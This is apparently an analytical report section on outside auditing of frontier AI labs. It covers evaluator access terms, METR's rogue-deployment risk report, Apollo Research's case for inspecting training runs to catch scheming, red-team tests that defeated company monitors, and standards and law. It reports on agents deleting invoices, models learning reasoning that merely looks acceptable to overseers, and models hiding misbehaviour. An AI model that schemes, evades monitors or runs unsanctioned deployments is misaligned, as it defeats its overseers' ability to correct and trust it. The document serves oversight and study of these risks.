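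METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* mentions commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its independence is still disputed. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. However, former employees know where a company is likely to keep its evidence. Disclosing such ties and using auditors from several backgrounds seems better than excluding everyone who has worked in the industry.

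An auditor who takes no money from a company still depends on it for access, and whoever sets the audit's scope determines which faults it can find. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but much of the article's argument rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

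Terms differed widely in 2026, even for the same evaluator.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March | The strongest internal models and a range of non-public information | The companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but could not block the report |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
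| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR may question in public |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced in November | Selected models, training checkpoints and data | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the second arrangement. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A company's power to veto reviews still matters when it goes unused, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed and cannot tell how many it suppressed.

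The third arrangement is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval. The third adds employee-like access, with company hardware and office space, which six METR employees have. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

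METR's people are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding customer data is reasonable in most investigations, but it would severely limit an audit of a train, serve and act loop, where customers' sessions are the training data.

Private access can reveal what a public statement leaves out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but only someone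 who had read the private version could tell how close the estimate was to two.

The public still had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that redactions had removed some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Such redactions may protect real secrets, but an auditor should at least be able to say which conclusions depend on the missing evidence.

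### One release, a period or a training run

Outside evaluators usually examine a single release and get the final checkpoint shortly before the public does. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

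Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The argument is sound, since OpenAI described the main model as a research prototype it never intended to release, so there would have been no release test. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model.

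An audit of an organisation examines how a company used and controlled its models over a stated period. A training-run assessment examines what behaviour was rewarded in a single run. In the invoice case, a release test could show whether the newest checkpoint still deletes invoices. An audit of the organisation would check whether all 48 releases in the ten days had passed the gate, and a training-run assessment would look for the reward that taught the model to delete invoices.

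### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to an audit of several organisations over a period. It covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could include.

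METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's countermeasures. It expected potential rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

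That is an informed judgement about risk, not a finding that a given control worked a given number of times. METR's tests of monitoring systems come closer to such a finding. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents. In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee carried out. In both tests, the testers found new vulnerabilities in systems that the companies were relying on.

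METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report, but it sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. It let them redact or anonymise their own information, and marked a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Naming the participants at the start would remove that doubt, though some companies might then refuse to join.

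METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which also influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It seldom pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices give no reason to doubt the main conclusion, but they make the report a poor guide to which of the four companies had the weakest controls.

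### Assessing a training run

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for training-run assessments in a post on the forum LessWrong. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A competent schemer might look harmless after training, but earlier in training, before it had learned when it could get away with misbehaving, it might write out its reasoning or misbehave openly.

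The argument assumes that scheming is detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect at the end. Apollo Research thinks it more likely than not that both are true, but it is very uncertain and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. A more ordinary fault in Composer is another reason to inspect models during training. Composer learned to make broken tool calls and later unlearned the habit, so a test of the final checkpoint would show neither the fault nor the correction.

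Apollo Research distinguishes three kinds of assessment.

| Kind | What the assessor examines | What it can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Checkpoints from the middle of training | A tendency that appeared and later vanished from view | The model's raw reasoning, which rivals could use in bulk to train their own models |
| Data inspection | Written examples, RL tasks, rewards and rollouts | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and where | Training methods that an assessor cannot forget |
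| Process review | A record of each problem the developer saw and how it responded | Whether repeated fixes removed a fault or only its visible signs | Relatively little, and the developer can redact it |

The process review addresses a problem that the other two can miss. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning in a model, add examples of nicer reasoning to its training, and repeat this each time the problem returns. Each fix is sensible, but after enough of them the engineers have in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good to them. An assessor could see this only in the record of what the engineers observed and did. In a loop, that record is much the same as the log of approved changes to data and reward code, so an operator who keeps the approvals described earlier already has most of what the assessor needs.

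Developers object that such inspections would expose some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research replies that the risk depends on the kind of secret. Training data are valuable in bulk, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. If 100,000 sessions take up 20 gigabytes and the assessor can export only 10 megabytes a day, copying them all would take more than five years. An unusual training method may fit in two sentences, so an export limit would not protect it. Developers would have to protect such methods with confidentiality agreements, or begin with an old run whose methods matter less.

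They could also start by sharing only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. This suits a loop because its checkpoints are only hours apart. For customers' sessions, another of Apollo Research's suggestions may work better. The assessor writes the instructions for a grading model, the developer runs it on the data, and the assessor receives the scores and perhaps a few examples. The assessor would have to check that the developer had not left out awkward sessions, for instance by checking the scores against the list of sessions whose hashes went into the lineage record at the time of training.

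Assessing a training run may cause less delay than testing before a release, because those tests need a nearly finished model and hold up its launch, whereas an assessor can study a run while it continues. In a loop, however, the run never ends, so the expense of assessing it continues indefinitely. Apollo Research doubts that the findings would improve products enough to justify the expense to developers, who already look hard for the faults that hurt sales. It has an interest in the argument because it intends to carry out such assessments itself, but its admission of this doubt makes its case more credible.

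### What METR asked for, and what OpenAI agreed to

In October 2026, METR published a proposal that Mother Jones describes as an attempt to set out a comprehensive method for understanding the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Independent experimenters would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. Reuters reports that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access.

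OpenAI's agreement with METR falls short of this. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the four agreements but points out that they do not fulfil OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

The agreement with Apollo Research is more promising for the study of training. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, and its first stage covers training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. That is material for all three kinds of assessment in the table above. The team will test four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) presents as conditions for safely continuing development:

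- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims like these are much easier to audit than a general statement that a model is safe, because one counterexample refutes the first or the third. They don't cover security flaws in an agent's code or unintended deletions, so the operator of a coding agent would need to make further claims.

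OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, which is a real safeguard. It is more troubling that Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But decisions often leave little evidence other than people's memories, so an assessor who hears about a bad decision only in an interview may be unable to publish it.

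Published findings must also affect the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry no weight in decisions about development. One remedy would be to let an assessor's unresolved finding count as a veto in the company's approval procedure, at least until senior managers answer it in writing.

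### How much access is enough

Companies and evaluators often mean different things by "access". Charnock and colleagues divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combine these into three access levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about it. At AL2, they also get a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word, and substantial information about it. At AL3, they can see the model's full internal activity, train it further, and get comprehensive information about it.

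The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires signatories to provide but does not define. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a step-change or a release that depends on the evaluation.

In a loop, every release is a minor update. An operator who applied the suggestion to each release separately would never have to go beyond AL1, even if the model had changed greatly since it was last examined in more depth. It would be better to measure the change from the version that evaluators last examined closely, just as a release gate needs a fixed reference.

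Some evaluations also take more than 20 business days, far longer than a checkpoint in a loop stays in service. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep stable access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. This access is essential for a loop, and it requires keeping the old harness and tools running along with the weights.

Deeper access creates security risks. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and those who can train the model could remove its safeguards. People who work for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Auditors are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

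Charnock and colleagues argue that precautions from other industries would probably contain these risks, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them, and logs of what auditors did. These precautions take staff time that small developers may lack, so the paper recommends having one person coordinate the evaluation and using standard terms to avoid renegotiation. The argument is about tests for dangerous capabilities. An auditor of approvals and records would need less access to the model and more to the release system.

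### Whether anyone can audit these risks yet

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the July attack, thinks people are discussing audits before the science can support them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she observes that companies do not make structured, standard, verifiable claims about risk, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to take control. If a company reports good results on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the model to do well on them. She would rather the evidence be public than have everyone rely on an expert's private judgement.

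Other researchers partly agree. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable as testing moves from a model to a system and then to several agents working together.

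Cotra's objection is strong against an opinion that a model is safe, but much weaker against an audit of controls. In an audit of controls, auditors check facts, such as whether a person approved each change to the reward code, whether the servers ran the signed checkpoint, and whether the monitor was on during every training run. They can do this now if the records exist. Two of the failures in the July attack were of this kind: monitoring was off, and a warning did not reach the people who approved a restart. A company could therefore publish an audit of its controls alongside the raw evidence about the model, without asking the auditor to certify the model's safety, which nobody knows how to measure.

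### What the law requires

According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Tom's Guide stresses that this oversight is voluntary and leaves the companies considerable control over what outsiders see. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting the pledge, though their terms differ a good deal from those Anthropic gave METR.

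The EU AI Act creates firmer duties, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisations that use the systems. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

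These articles would still not fully cover an agent that trains, serves and acts in one loop. A general coding agent is not normally high-risk. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when an agent in a simulated training run might attack somebody else's computers. The exclusion would not cover training on live sessions, because by then the system is already on the market.

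Some US states have taken up outside auditing. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency where people could report misconduct, which would give some protection against lenient auditors.

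Federal law could still displace state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In thezvi's view, it is stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Standards for management, logging and assurance

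ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, defined responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections when something goes wrong. An outside body can certify that a company meets it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit from the auditors every year. Composer could produce more than 5,000 checkpoints in three years, so the certificate can only cover how the company manages releases.

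ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems. Agreed log fields, whether from this standard or from the Internet-Drafts on agent records, would let an auditor compare companies without learning each one's format.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's description of its system and its controls, using criteria for security and, if the company chooses, other matters such as privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. That distinction matters for a loop, but the company's description determines what the audit covers. If the company treats new weights as data rather than a software change, the accountant may never look at the release gate.

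*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and co-authors in January 2026, proposes a scale specifically for frontier AI. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The levels show how thorough an audit was, which a certificate usually does not. AAL-4 is the natural target for a loop, though it would require the most access.

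The table compares the main options by the questions that matter most for a loop.

| | Records of actions | Approval of model and tool changes | Proof that controls work over time | Training runs that use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, automatic logs | A new assessment after a substantial modification | The provider monitors its own system | Generally not before release |
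| ISO/IEC 42001 | Its controls include event logs, at least while a system is in use | Through the company's own procedures | Yearly checks of the management system | If the company includes them |
| SOC 2 Type II | If they are among the company's controls | Yes for software, but weights depend on the description | Yes, for the stated period | If the company includes them |
| METR's pilot | No requirement | No requirement | A judgement about one month | Its subject was agents in internal use |
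| Training-run assessment | Needs rollouts and their details | Needs a record of interventions and the reasons for them | For one run | Yes |

None of these is satisfactory in every column, but the company in the invoice case could get most of what it needs by combining two of them. A SOC 2 Type II examination could cover the release gate, the tool gateway and the monitors, provided the description expressly includes checkpoints, tool definitions and training environments. A training-run assessment could examine what the model learned from the rewards. The company would have to arrange both itself, because neither procedure automatically includes the other.

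### How long an opinion stays valid

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, 64 days after the assessment period ended. A company releasing a checkpoint every five hours would have gone through about 300 versions in that time. The report still described February and March accurately, but a customer in May wanted current information.

An auditor should set a separate limit on each statement in an audit, rather than one expiry date for all of them, because some remain useful for longer than others. "This checkpoint deleted no invoices in 300 tests" will always be true of that checkpoint, but it stops describing the service at the next release. "Between January and June, nobody could release a checkpoint that had failed its tests" will also remain true, and it is reasonable evidence about July if the gate, its rules and the people with access are still the same.

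The second kind of statement is practical even at this pace. One release every five hours adds up to 1,752 a year. Software can check all of them for a valid signature, the right version of the release rules and a passing score. People need to examine only what it cannot judge, such as whether a waiver had a good reason. If auditors choose 60 releases at random and find no faults in the decisions, the 95% upper bound on the share of the year's releases with a fault is about 5%, or some 88 releases. That may be good enough for paperwork errors, but auditors would want a larger sample for a fault that could delete customers' files, or a control that makes the fault impossible.

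After the period covered by a SOC 2 report ends, companies often issue a bridge letter in which management states that nothing important has changed since. This works poorly for an agent that trains, serves and acts in one loop, because the system is always changing and the assurance comes from the management being audited. The auditor could instead list the events that would suspend its opinion, such as a new network route for training runs, a monitor that was off for longer than one release cycle, a serious incident, or a model that has drifted too far from the version the auditor tested.

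The list of changes that suspend the auditor's opinion has to be short. If every edit to the reward code suspended it and researchers edited the code weekly, no opinion would last long enough to be useful. The opinion could stay in force after an ordinary edit if the edit went through the approval procedure the auditor had examined. The auditor would review a sample of these edits each month and withdraw the opinion if too many had skipped a step.

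The operator should not decide whether to report a suspending event, since it would have the most reason to stay silent when the event is serious. The release service and the tool gateway can automatically send the auditor a signed notice with the latest hash of the audit trail. A missing notice would then also be a warning. Customers could check whether the opinion is in force before they connect the agent to a payment system, much as a browser checks whether a website's certificate is still valid.

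An auditor that is present all year would probably start to advise on the controls it later has to judge. Financial auditing has the same problem, and US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. A loop makes almost 9,000 releases in that time, so its operator would do well to change auditors sooner.
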